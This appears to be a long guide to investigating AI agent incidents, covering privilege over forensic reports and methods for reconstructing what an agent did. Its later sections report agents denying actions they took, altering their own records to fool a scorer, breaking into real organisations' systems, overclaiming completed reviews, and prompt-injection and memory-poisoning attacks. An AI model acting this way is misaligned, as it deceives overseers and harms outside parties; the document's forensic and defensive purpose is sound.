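| Case | Who hired the investigator | Who received the findings | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (Minnesota, 2015) | Outside counsel engaged one Verizon team; a second Verizon team did the ordinary investigation | Counsel and a task force working for them | Mostly protected; Target had to produce its chief executive's updates to the board |
| Premera (Oregon, 2017) | Premera hired Mandiant before it knew of the breach; outside counsel took over supervision later | Outside counsel, under the amended contract | Not protected |
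| Capital One (Virginia, 2020) | Capital One had Mandiant on retainer; outside counsel joined a new agreement after the breach | Counsel, the board, about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm | Not protected |
| Clark Hill (District of Columbia, 2021) | Outside counsel hired Duff & Phelps | Inside and outside counsel, some of the firm's leaders and IT staff, and the FBI | Not protected |
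| Rutter's (Pennsylvania, 2021) | Outside counsel hired Kroll | Rutter's | Not protected |
| McMenamins (Washington State, 2023) | Outside counsel hired Stroz Friedberg | Counsel and the company | Not protected |

In Premera and Capital One, an existing contract with Mandiant undermined the claim of privilege. Premera, a health insurer, had Mandiant examining its systems when Mandiant found the intruders. The amended contract put lawyers in charge but left the description of the work unchanged, so the court treated it as the same work under new supervision. Capital One had a statement of work from early 2019 for 285 hours of support, which already promised a detailed final report after any breach, according to FBT Gibbons' *What's in your report?* In July, Capital One, its outside lawyers and Mandiant signed a new agreement (Heuer 2020, *Data Breach Report in Capital One Litigation Not Privileged*).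 The court accepted that litigation was likely by then but still ordered disclosure of the report, because a similar one would have existed anyway. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* notes that Capital One did not appeal.

A company whose usual security consultant also reviews its AI agents would have the same problem. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* recommends that outside counsel retain the consultant under a separate agreement that covers only the incident and ties the work to legal advice or expected litigation.

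A new contract wasn't enough to secure privilege for Clark Hill, a law firm whose former client sued it after a hack. *Court Chips Away at Privilege Protections for Cyber Forensic Reports*, by Pastore, Dembosky and colleagues, explains that the firm claimed to have run two tracks: its regular security vendor, eSentire, investigated for business purposes, while Duff & Phelps worked for the lawyers. In *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC*, Judge Boasberg (2021) didn't believe that eSentire had run a separate investigation. He found that Duff & Phelps, which Clark Hill had brought in two days after discovering the attack, did the investigative work instead of eSentire. Proskauer's account of the ruling adds that Clark Hill offered no evidence of any findings by eSentire, and that the report supposedly written for the lawyers contained advice on repairs.

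Bracewell's *Privilege Dwindles for Data Breach Reports* describes how Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, hired counsel on the day it received two security alerts, and how counsel immediately hired an investigator. Acting so early may have weakened the company's claim to privilege. The court required litigation to be the main purpose of the work, but the alerts showed only a possible breach, so the first purpose was to find out whether anything had happened. Agent incidents often begin with similar uncertainty. For example, files may be missing, and nobody is sure whether an agent, a script or a person deleted them. A report from that stage will be difficult to protect as privileged, whoever commissions it.

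McMenamins, a hotel and pub company hit by ransomware, lost its privilege claim for reasons similar to those in Clark Hill's case, and McDonald Hopkins' *Leonard v. McMenamins* places both cases in one line of decisions. Target is the exception because it ran a real ordinary investigation, so the court could believe that the lawyers' team was doing different work.

Two newer rulings show that courts may protect some documents from an investigation and not others. In Samsung's case in 2024, a New Jersey court ordered disclosure of slides and a report with technical findings, but protected a memo that the forensic firm had prepared at counsel's direction and that contained counsel's impressions. In Lakeview Loan Servicing's case in March 2025, a Florida court refused to protect reports written mainly to comply with regulation. If a statute requires a company to investigate an agent's failure,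 the report it writes for that purpose will probably be vulnerable to disclosure for the same reason.

### FirstEnergy

In October 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a much more generous view of privilege. Prosecutors were investigating FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, over a bribery scheme involving a state politician. The company and its board each hired outside counsel to investigate, according to Bricker Graydon's *Sixth Circuit Decision Protects Counsel-Derived Investigations from Discovery*, and shareholders who had sued wanted the results. The district court ordered production because FirstEnergy had used the findings for business decisions, such as dismissing staff. The Sixth Circuit vacated that order, holding that the test for attorney-client privilege is "simply whether a company seeks legal advice", as quoted in Health Law Advisor's *Outside Counsel's Internal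 Investigations, Including Those Relating to Health Care, Are Privileged*. It doesn't matter how the company later uses the advice, or that much of the work is fact-finding, since a lawyer can't advise without facts.

The FirstEnergy decision helps a company whose lawyers ask whether staff broke the law by deploying an agent. It probably helps less with a consultant's report on why the agent chose a particular command. The case concerned lawyers investigating suspected crime, and the decision binds federal courts in only four states. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) applies its lessons to data breaches but expects plaintiffs to keep challenging claims of privilege. Debevoise & Plimpton, which had represented Capital One, still called the area a "legal minefield" in *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), seven months after the decision. Law firms have an interest in recommending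 investigations that law firms run, so their warnings about privilege are more persuasive than their enthusiasm for it.

### One investigation, two tracks or an open one

A single investigation directed by counsel is the simplest arrangement to keep privileged. Lawyers hire the specialists, decide the questions and control who reads the answers. This suits suspected fraud or sabotage by an employee, where the legal question comes first. It has a serious drawback after an ordinary agent failure, because the engineers who set permissions need the findings most, but sharing them with those engineers weakens the privilege claim. Clark Hill's decision to give its report to IT staff was one of the facts that counted against its claim. Withholding the findings may not save the claim either. If this is the only investigation, a court can easily conclude that the company needed it to run the business,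 and order disclosure after months in which nobody could learn from it.

OpenAI's leaders had this problem in July, when they did not know what other staff had already found. Nobody has attributed that to lawyers, but a company that limits an investigation's findings to a small legal group deliberately creates a similar problem.

In a two-track investigation, an operations team finds the immediate cause, repairs the system and writes an incident report that opponents can probably obtain. A separate team under counsel works on liability, claims against vendors and likely defences. This lets the company fix things quickly and still get confidential advice. But the company has to pay two teams to read the same transcripts, and few people understand agent records well. The teams may also reach different conclusions about why the agent acted, and outsiders may learn that a second theory exists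 even if the document setting it out stays protected.

This arrangement fails if the company doesn't actually run the operations track, as at Clark Hill, or if the reports overlap. In the litigation over American Medical Collection Agency's breach, disclosing a shorter forensic report waived work-product protection for the full one, because the short version revealed the investigation's methods and findings. Condensing the lawyers' report into a public summary is therefore a bad idea, and it is safer for each team to write from the original records.

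An open investigation produces one report, written with the expectation that outsiders will read it. This is the quickest approach and lets the most people learn from the incident, and it avoids a fight over privilege that the company might lose anyway. The main risk is that early wrong guesses will be used against the company. An engineer who writes on the first evening that "everyone knew this would happen" may just be venting, but a plaintiff's lawyer could read the sentence to a jury. Investigators can reduce this risk by separating observations from guesses and dating their corrections. If PocketOS had run such an investigation, its first timeline would have listed the backups as destroyed, and the next would have listed them as recovered.

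The open form is usually the best choice for a contained failure that injured no customers. Two tracks are worth the expense when outsiders have lost money or data, or when a regulator is likely to ask questions. In either case, the company should make repairs and warn affected people without waiting for the lawyers' conclusions.

Labeling a document privileged doesn't make it so. In September 2026, a California judge ordered Meta to review 300 of its privilege claims again after plaintiffs complained of a "culture of privilege abuse". The plaintiffs cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the shorthand for withheld documents, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. A company that labels every engineering message privileged makes its valid claims harder to believe.

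### Interviewing the staff

The investigator should interview the people who wrote the agent's rules, created the credentials it used, chose its permissions and supervised the run. They may know things that no log contains, for example that an engineer approved a command because forty similar requests that morning had all been harmless. It is best to ask people what they remember before showing them the transcript or the agent's explanation, because a fluent account from the model can easily replace a hazy memory.

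If a US company wants privilege to cover the interview, its lawyer should begin with an Upjohn warning, named after the 1981 case. The lawyer tells the employee that:

- the lawyer represents the company and does not represent the employee;
- the conversation is privileged, but the privilege belongs to the company;
- the company alone may decide to waive it, and may pass what the employee says to prosecutors, regulators or others;
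- the employee should keep the conversation confidential, but remains free to disclose the underlying facts.

Without the warning, an engineer might reasonably believe that the lawyer also represented her, and later try to stop the company from disclosing what she said. A lawyer who asks employees for confidentiality should also tell them plainly that they may still go to the authorities. In 2015, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the contractor KBR over interview forms that threatened to discipline staff who discussed the matter without the legal department's approval, because the threat could deter them from reporting to the agency. If an engineer may face dismissal or a claim against her, she may need her own lawyer.

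A non-lawyer may conduct the interview, and an engineer is often a sensible choice because they will ask better questions about agent permissions. BCLP's *Protecting Privilege and Confidentiality When Using AI Tools* (2026) advises that the interviewer act at counsel's express direction and tell the witness about this and any use of AI. Automatic note-takers need particular attention because at least thirteen US states require everyone's consent to recording, and a consumer service may reserve the right to reuse what it records. A word-for-word transcript also gets less protection than a lawyer's notes, which mix what the witness said with what the lawyer thought of it.

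### When investigators use AI

Investigators use AI to read long transcripts, summarise interviews and test theories. In 2026, US courts began to decide whether opposing parties can see investigators' exchanges with the AI.

In *Heppner*, decided in February, a former executive who knew prosecutors were targeting him had used Anthropic's Claude to work out possible defences. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' text and disclose it to regulators, so Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality. The work-product claim failed because his lawyers hadn't asked him to use Claude, and sending them the results later did not make the documents work product.

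The next month, in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, a Colorado magistrate judge, Dominguez Braswell (2026), protected a man who was using AI to represent himself in an employment discrimination case. But she made him name any tool he had given the other side's confidential information, and she barred such information from mainstream chatbots.

The two decisions differ partly because they apply different rules. Heppner's was a criminal case, and appeals court rulings that bind Rakoff describe work product as material prepared by or at the request of counsel. Morgan's was a civil case under Rule 26(b)(3), which protects material a party prepares. Morgan was also his own advocate, whereas Heppner had lawyers and acted without them. Telling an outsider normally destroys attorney-client confidentiality, but work product stays protected unless the disclosure reaches an adversary or makes it much more likely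 that an adversary will get the material. Dominguez Braswell thought it highly unlikely that a chatbot company would give the text to the other side unless legal process forced it to.

The division isn't simply between criminal and civil cases, however. Rakoff expressly disagreed with an earlier civil decision that protected a party's own preparation, so he might well rule the same way in a company's lawsuit.

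Bridget Mary McCormack and Shlomo Klapper object more broadly that Rakoff treated Claude like a person receiving a confidence when it was closer to a word processor. Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026) reply in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* that, unlike a word processor, a model trained on users' text could in theory reproduce some of it for a stranger. They also point out that Rakoff had to follow his appeals court's narrow rule on work product. Their reply on work product is strong, but the training argument depends on the AI product, because many business contracts prohibit training on customers' data.

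Most later decisions favour protection. The closest to a company's situation is *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, decided in Texas on 3 June. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the party had lawyers and its representative had used ChatGPT to support the litigation. The judge read the chats privately and protected most of them, though the party had to identify every document from the other side that it had shared with the tool. The next day, a New York court quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented man's entire account. These are trial-court rulings, and no appeals court had considered the question when Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* surveyed them.

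Using an AI's output as evidence can weaken the protection for the prompts behind it. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, in December 2025, a California court treated lawyers' test prompts as protected opinion. But *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) reports that once the music companies planned to present the results through witnesses, they had to produce all the prompts and outputs that their investigators and client witnesses had used after the suit began, including failed attempts. Prompts that the lawyers wrote but never gave to those witnesses stayed protected. By the same logic, if an investigator reruns a company's agent fifty times and wants to tell a jury about the eight runs that deleted something, the company would have to produce the other forty-two as well.

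Expert witnesses have even less room to keep their prompts private. A Connecticut judge ruled in November 2026 that an environmental group had to disclose the prompts its expert's team had used to select documents with GPT-4o. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that nobody had kept a complete record of them. An expert who may testify about an agent should therefore save every prompt from the start and shouldn't share a workspace with the lawyers.

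Giving a local AI agent access to confidential files may also breach a protective order. On 2 December 2026, a Kansas magistrate judge found that a man whom Airbnb was suing had breached such an order by giving a Codex workspace access to a folder containing Airbnb's confidential files. He said he had uploaded nothing, but the judge held that access counted as submission (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). An investigator who obtains a vendor's logs under a protective order should check the order's terms before letting an agent search the evidence folder.

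### When an employee asks a chatbot, or the agent, what went wrong

If an engineer asks the agent for an explanation while trying to restore service, the exchange is not protected, even under the reasoning in *Morgan*, because she is doing her ordinary job and not preparing for litigation. Crane's exchange with his agent at PocketOS was probably similar, and in any case he published it.

Suppose customers have threatened to sue, and a manager pastes the logs into a public chatbot and asks who is liable. Her exchange with the chatbot is not an attorney-client communication. Whether it is work product depends on the court. *Heppner* suggests it is not, and *Tate* suggests it is. *Morgan* supports her on the text of the rule but not on the facts, because the company has lawyers and she bypassed them. If she also pastes in a lawyer's email, she may lose the privilege in that email. Rakoff took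 this view of anything Heppner had learned from his lawyers and shared with the chatbot. Cohen & Gresser's *SDNY Rules That AI-Generated Documents Are Not Privileged* warns that a senior employee's inputs may waive the company's privilege.

The investigation is best protected if counsel instructs an engineer, in writing, to question a separate copy of the agent and report only to counsel. Rakoff suggested that a chatbot used at a lawyer's direction "might arguably" count as the lawyer's agent, but this is far from certain. The contract with the AI supplier should also prohibit training on the company's data and restrict its disclosure. The company can't safely infer these terms from the product's name, because Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* found that some services sold for business use offer no more legal protection than consumer ones.

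### England and Australia

English law has two forms of privilege. Legal advice privilege covers confidential communications between lawyer and client made for the dominant purpose of giving or getting legal advice. Litigation privilege also covers communications with third parties, such as forensic consultants, but only when the communications are made for the dominant purpose of litigation that is under way or reasonably in prospect.

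It can be hard to tell who within a company counts as the client. In *Three Rivers (No 5)* in 2003, the Bank of England had set up a small unit to deal with lawyers during an inquiry into a bank's collapse. The Court of Appeal treated that unit as the client, so legal advice privilege did not cover documents that other staff prepared, even if they were meant for the lawyers. A year later, in *Three Rivers (No 6)*, the House of Lords interpreted legal advice broadly, to include advice on how to present a case to an inquiry, but it did not decide who the client was. An English company therefore can't assume, as a US company often can after an Upjohn warning, that notes of an interview with the engineer who configured an agent are privileged.

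Litigation privilege can protect material that legal advice privilege does not cover. In *SFO v ENRC* (2018), the Serious Fraud Office wanted interview notes and accountants' work from a mining company's internal bribery investigation. The High Court ordered disclosure of most of it, but the Court of Appeal reversed much of that order because prosecution had been reasonably in prospect and the dominant purpose was preparing to avoid or resist it. The court also criticised the narrow definition of the client in legal advice privilege but considered itself bound by it. After an agent failure, interview notes are fairly safe from disclosure if a claim is already likely and the interviews are mainly about that claim. If managers mainly want to know how to fix the agent, the company may have to disclose the notes. English courts have not yet decided how privilege applies to material that autonomous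 agents produce. WilmerHale's *Protecting Legal Professional Privilege in the Age of AI* recommends recording the legal purpose and supervising lawyer for each task that produces such material.

Australian courts also apply a dominant-purpose test, and have applied it strictly to reports on data breaches. After the telecoms company Optus lost customers' data in 2022, its chief executive announced an independent review by Deloitte. Optus's lawyers formally engaged Deloitte later that month. The Federal Court refused to protect the report because Optus also wanted the review to identify causes and improve its management of cyber risk. Optus lost its appeal in May 2024. In 2025 a judge similarly refused to protect Deloitte's reports for the health insurer Medibank, which served public and regulatory purposes as well as legal ones, but did protect some material from other specialists. If a company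 publicly presents a review as a way to learn lessons before its lawyers commission it, that statement may therefore undermine a later claim of privilege.

### How sharing findings can lose the protection

Sharing a protected report with an AI vendor is particularly risky because the vendor may become a defendant or blame the company. Disclosure to a likely adversary usually waives both US protections. A common-interest agreement, under which parties with a shared legal interest exchange privileged material, may help if the company and the vendor face the same claimant. Wanting the product to work again is a commercial interest and does not qualify. The company can normally give the vendor what it needs for repairs, such as request numbers, commands and error messages, without sending any legal analysis.

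Insurers need prompt notice and enough facts to assess a claim, but an insurer can become an opponent if it disputes cover. US courts disagree on whether the relationship between insurer and policyholder is enough to preserve privilege in what the company shares. The company should therefore send the incident chronology first and get counsel's advice before sending an opinion on who was at fault.

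Most US federal appeals courts reject selective waiver, the idea that a company can show a privileged document to the government and still withhold it from private plaintiffs. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, an intentional waiver may also extend to undisclosed material on the same subject if fairness requires the two to be read together. Oral summaries can also waive protection. In 2017, a Florida federal court found that lawyers had waived protection for their interview notes by describing the interviews to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Morrison Foerster suggests that a confidentiality agreement with the agency may reduce this risk. A court order under Rule 502(d) gives stronger protection because it also binds other courts, but the company can get one only when litigation is pending. English law, by contrast, generally allows a company to show a privileged document to a regulator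 for a limited purpose and keep privilege against everyone else, if it makes the limits clear beforehand.

A multinational company also has to check whether privilege covers in-house lawyers in each country involved. Austria, Italy and Sweden, among others, generally do not treat an in-house lawyer's communications with colleagues as privileged. If the agent's supervisors work in such a country, outside counsel may have to interview them and receive the findings.

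## Reconstructing what the agent did

The records of an incident come from several companies, in different formats and often timestamped by different clocks. The investigator has to combine them into one timeline, from what the model read to what changed in the outside world. It is safer to start from the systems the agent changed than from the transcript. The transcript is the easiest record to read, but agents often describe their own work wrongly.

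*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) studied agents that handled bank customers' requests under conduct rules. The agent broke a rule in 287 episodes, and in 26.1% of those, two AI judges agreed that it had denied taking an action it had taken. Someone who read only the messages to customers would have recorded each of these denials as a correct refusal.

### The method in five steps

1. Put every record on one clock. Services log in different time zones, and their clocks drift. An event that appears in two records, such as a payment with the same reference number in both, shows how far apart the clocks are.
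2. List every change in the affected systems, using those systems' own records. The list should include changes that nobody has complained about.
3. Match each change to a tool call, by request number if there is one and otherwise by time, target and amount. Keep a separate list of changes without a call and calls without a change, because the explanation is often there.
4. For each call that matters, work out what text the model had in its context window at that moment, including documents, earlier results and memory files, and what compaction had already removed.
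5. Mark each finding as recorded, inferred or unknown. A finding is recorded if the investigator can point to the entry that establishes it. An inferred finding also needs an assumption, which belongs in the report next to it. Everything else is unknown, however likely it seems.

Working out when an agent took each step can be difficult. To estimate the times missing from OpenAI's transcripts, METR's team looked for moments when an agent saw the real time, for example in a reply from a web server, and assumed that the steps in between were evenly spaced. To test the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where estimating was easy, and the worst estimate was about nine hours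 off. An investigator who relies on estimated times shouldn't claim to know the order of two events that are closer together than the likely error.

### A worked example: the refund agent

A retailer's agent might handle refund requests overnight and report 398 refunds in its morning summary. A customer then phones to say she has received her money twice.

The investigator starts with the payment service's ledger, which shows 412 refunds averaging $440, or $181,280 in total. The agent's tool log shows 398 successes and 14 timeouts, and the agent retried each call that timed out. The log is in UTC and the ledger is in Chicago time, so the investigator converts the times and then compares the refunds that succeeded at the first attempt. Each ledger entry comes about two seconds after its tool call, which is an ordinary delay, so the clocks are in sync.

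A timeout means only that the agent's software stopped waiting for a reply. It doesn't show whether the payment service carried out the request. Matching the entries by request number settles this:

| Tool calls | Result in the tool log | Entries in the payment ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 384 first attempts | Success | 384 refunds |
| 14 first attempts | Timeout | 14 refunds |
| 14 retries | Success | 14 refunds |
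| 412 in total | 398 successes, 14 timeouts | 412 refunds |

All 14 timed-out calls had gone through, so 14 customers received two payments, and the retailer overpaid by $6,160. The agent's figure of 398 was correct for customers but 14 too low for payments. An investigator who checked the summary against the tool log would have found that they agreed, because both depended on the replies that reached the agent.

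The transcript shows that the model received each timeout message and requested the refund again without checking the order first. The payment service would have rejected a repeat request with the same reference number, but the agent software created a new number for every call. Both facts are recorded. Either checking the order or reusing the reference number would have prevented the double payments.

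The investigator then looks at what the model had read. At 21:40 it retrieved a policy document that let it pay refunds of up to $5,000 without a person's approval, but the retailer's real limit was $500. Before 21:40 the agent had passed two requests above $500 to a member of staff, and afterwards it paid such requests itself. The double payments came from the timeouts and would have happened under the correct limit too, so the retailer has two faults to fix.

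| Finding | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made 412 refunds, worth $181,280 | Recorded | Ledger, matched to tool calls by request number |
| Fourteen customers received two payments | Recorded | Two ledger entries for each order |
| The model read the wrong limit at 21:40 | Recorded | Retrieval result in the transcript |
| The wrong limit led the agent to pay refunds above $500 | Inferred | Its behaviour changed after 21:40, but only two earlier requests allow a comparison |
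| How the wrong figure got into the document | Unknown | The document system's edit history has not arrived |

If the ledger had no request numbers, the investigator would have to match entries by order, amount and time. The investigator would probably reach the same conclusion about the timeouts, but would have to mark it as inferred.

### Tying a finding to a record

An investigator can reach the right answer without having the evidence for it, and AI tools make this more likely. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, using saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. In one run, an agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it, and noted that it had relied on "in-3". An investigator can see from the log that the account number was on the bill, but can confirm that "in-3" means the bill only if somebody has kept the table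 that links such labels to records. Yun and colleagues call the link between a label and its record a binding.

Two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the records of 64 cases. For one value in each case, such as an account number, the models had to say whether it appeared in the user's request, which earlier records contained it, and which of those records the agent had cited. In 28 cases, the question about citations could not be answered without the table, so the correct answer for a model that lacked the table was that the evidence was insufficient.

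| The 28 cases that needed the table | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims without the table | 26 | 21 |
| Of those, claims that happened to be correct | 22 | 12 |
| Supported answers with the table | 24 | 21 |
| Unsupported claims with the table | 4 | 5 |

Sonnet's 22 correct guesses are dangerous in an investigation because a reader can't tell them from the four wrong ones, a problem that a test of accuracy alone would miss. Asking a second model doesn't solve this. In 11 of the 64 cases, both models' answers contained the same correct but unsupported claim, so their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

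A simple program that searched for the value and looked up the label made no errors in the 64 cases, and it gave no answer when the evidence was missing. Even with the table, each model got 15 of the 64 wrong. Investigators should therefore use an ordinary program for questions that only require matching text and looking up numbers. Yun and colleagues also gave the models the agent's own written account of its actions, but this did not help them find where a value had come from. Luna's score fell from 60 to 55 out of 64, and Sonnet's fell from 64 to 63.

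The study covers 13 tasks in one simulated bank. The researchers removed the tables themselves, so the results don't show how often real logs lack them. A binding also shows only which record the agent cited, and the agent may have acted for some other reason. Still, keeping the table takes little effort. If the refund agent had justified a payment by citing "policy 2", the investigator would need to know which document and version that was.

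### Error, injection, stolen credentials or a human instruction

An investigator has to establish that the agent did something before asking why. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) credits earlier work by Schneider and Breitinger with treating whether an AI system caused an event, and if so what triggered it, as a forensic problem in its own right. Four explanations cover most cases, and each can be mistaken for something else.

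| Explanation | Evidence for it | What to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | The service logged an operation that matches no tool call, often from an unfamiliar network address | A script the agent started earlier, another agent, or a gap in the transcript |
| Human instruction | The request appears in the transcript and in the system where the person typed it | Text that software labelled as the user's |
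| Prompt injection | Material the agent read contained an instruction, and the later call served that instruction | An injected instruction that the agent read and ignored |
| Agent's error | The model had correct instructions and data in view and departed from them | Poisoned memory from an earlier session |

An operation without a matching tool call does not prove theft, because it may come from a script that an agent started earlier. When METR traced messages to the agents that wrote them, it found that one came from a background script, which posted it about three and a half hours after the transcript of the agent that started the script ended. Scheduled tasks can cause the same confusion, since an action at three in the morning may result from a request a user made weeks earlier. OpenClaw, the assistant that Gruber and Hilgert examined, keeps the definitions of scheduled tasks in one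 file and the logs of their runs in others. Gruber and Hilgert class actions as instructed, interpreted, autonomous or indeterminate. The last label is useful because an investigator without it will be tempted to force every action into one of the others.

To recognise an injection, an investigator can compare the harmful call with what the user asked for. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the request authorised the action, whether the action had the right target, and whether it respected the user's constraints. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to download a software release from a website and upload it to GitHub. Hidden instructions on the web page lead the agent to register an attacker's access key, read emails, verify the GitHub account and clear its own working memory, while still carrying on with the upload. An investigator who started from the cleared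 memory and traced only the data passed between calls would miss some of these steps, because clearing the memory takes no input from the others. *AgentTracer* instead uses the agent's written reasoning to connect the calls.

In tests on logs of successful attacks mixed with 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls, the method found the step at which the injected text entered in 94.17% of cases. That is a good result, but finding where an attack entered is a different task from recognising that there was no attack. The method also needs the agent's reasoning, which vendors often withhold, and assumes that nobody has altered the logs.

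Agent error is the easiest explanation to overuse, because it seems to fit whenever the investigator finds no other. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a case in which poisoned shared memory was mistaken for a fault in the model. It also warns that people may blame a user's instruction when untrusted data from a tool was the decisive cause. A finding of error should therefore rest on evidence that the model had the right information and went against it. The refund agent's payments above $500 don't meet this standard, because the document it was given allowed them. The cause is a human mistake if the edit history shows that an employee typed an extra zero, but an attack if an outsider changed the figure. The agent's transcript would look the same in both cases.

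### Finding where malicious content entered

To clean up after an agent reads something malicious, the company has to find the file or message that carried it and the point in the software that let it in. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a user of GPT-Researcher, a program that writes research summaries, who received a summary containing false information. The agent's log was enough to rule out invention by the model and doctored web pages, so the remaining explanation was a poisoned document in the knowledge base. But the log did not record which function in the program had loaded the document. The source code contained 1,895 function calls that could have brought in outside content. Using the log to exclude irrelevant parts of the program still left 1,518 calls, which would have taken hours to check by hand.

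The researchers' tool, Origin, sorts the program's functions into a few groups, such as those that retrieve stored material and those that assemble the prompt. The analyst can then ask which data could have flowed from one group to another, and trace only those paths. In the GPT-Researcher case, two queries left one candidate call. If the program had logged that call's input, the company would know which of hundreds of files to delete, and if it hadn't, the developers would know where to add logging. An analyst using Origin identified the right entry point in all eight attacks that Cai and colleagues studied, across five applications, with two to four queries per attack. The queries left the analyst only 6% to 36% of the program's data-flow map to inspect.

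In one of these attacks, the attacker sent a chat message to an assistant called Quivr, which stored it in memory and later retrieved it in a conversation with somebody else. An investigator who looked only at the harmful conversation would have mistaken the memory entry for the source. With any agent that keeps a memory, investigators therefore need to find out when each relevant entry was written and in which session.

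Origin works for programs in which the developer's code fixes the order of steps. Cai and colleagues exclude agents like OpenClaw, whose model chooses each next step, and the PocketOS agent probably worked the same way. Investigators of those agents have to work backwards through the tool results in the transcript, as Yao and colleagues do, and some entry points will stay unknown.

### Records the agent could write to

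All these methods depend on accurate records, but an agent may be able to alter its own. METR, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, found deliberate alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face incident. The agents were trying to mislead an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. Every alteration it found was a small test and easy to spot, and METR found no case where an agent had used one to hide something larger. It could not rule out more skilful alterations, which might leave no sign in the transcript.

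The 7% comes from agents that were trying to cheat in a test of hacking ability, so it is weak evidence of how often a refund agent would do this. But it shows that an investigator can't assume a transcript is accurate just because software produced it. For each important record, the investigator should check whether the agent could write to it directly, through an administrator account, or by controlling the machine that ran the logging software. If so, the investigator should confirm the finding with a record the agent couldn't write to, such as a bank's ledger, a hosting company's access log or the recipient's copy of an email.

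Logging on a system separate from the agent's helps a great deal. The agents in the Hugging Face incident often edited log files that they could reach, but a different system had produced the transcripts that METR read, so the edits didn't affect those transcripts. In the refund case, the ledger is strong evidence because the agent can add payments to it but can't edit old ones. A notes field in which the agent explains each refund is much weaker evidence, even if the payment service stores it.

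When two records don't match, the investigator should check for timeouts, restarts and truncated files before concluding that either record was tampered with. In most companies, these faults cause mismatches far more often than deception does.

### Searching for further cases

Once the investigator understands one incident, the company has to find out whether the same thing happened in other runs. Anthropic did this in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude might have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and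 neither had noticed, so it could not have relied on their complaints to discover those incidents.

The review was fast but incomplete. In October, Anthropic reported that it had used AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts, and that the agents had missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the batch in August while compiling transcripts for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, three months before any Anthropic had known about.

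Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that contained such signs. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is a useful check on whether the search catches incidents like those four, but it would have missed any harmful run whose transcript contained no sign of internet access.

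The first search failed because its list of runs was incomplete. A company should build its list from a source independent of the agent's own logs, such as the model vendor's billing records, and explain any differences between the list and the logs. A search can also miss incidents if it defines a case too narrowly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions automated monitors that looked for models exploiting a flaw to escape a test environment. In the July incidents, the models used a connection that somebody had left open, so a search limited to such escapes could have missed them.

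Investigators can often search the affected system instead of the transcripts. To find other double payments, the retailer can search the payment service's records for every order with two refunds in the past year. The search takes minutes and would include payments from runs whose transcripts no longer exist.

### What AI reviewers miss, and how to check them

No team can read a thousand transcripts of millions of words each, so investigators give much of the reading to AI. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits for this in six days. Its AI reviewers made errors that the team did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and in one case did not make clear that an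 agent's conduct was plainly malicious. An early search for deception missed the altered records, which METR found while following up other results. METR then ran a search specifically for tampering. The reviewing model was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was deceptive.

Anthropic met a similar problem when it tested new monitors on its own incidents. Monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Fresh copies of the same model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them individual tool results without the earlier context. It therefore makes sense to have one reviewer read only the actions and results and another read the full transcript, and then examine where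 they disagree.

An AI reviewer may also not read everything it is given. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files small enough to fit in their context windows. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent claimed a full review or did not mention the gap in its final report. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The investigator should therefore check the reviewer's tool log to see which transcripts it opened, and not rely on its report.

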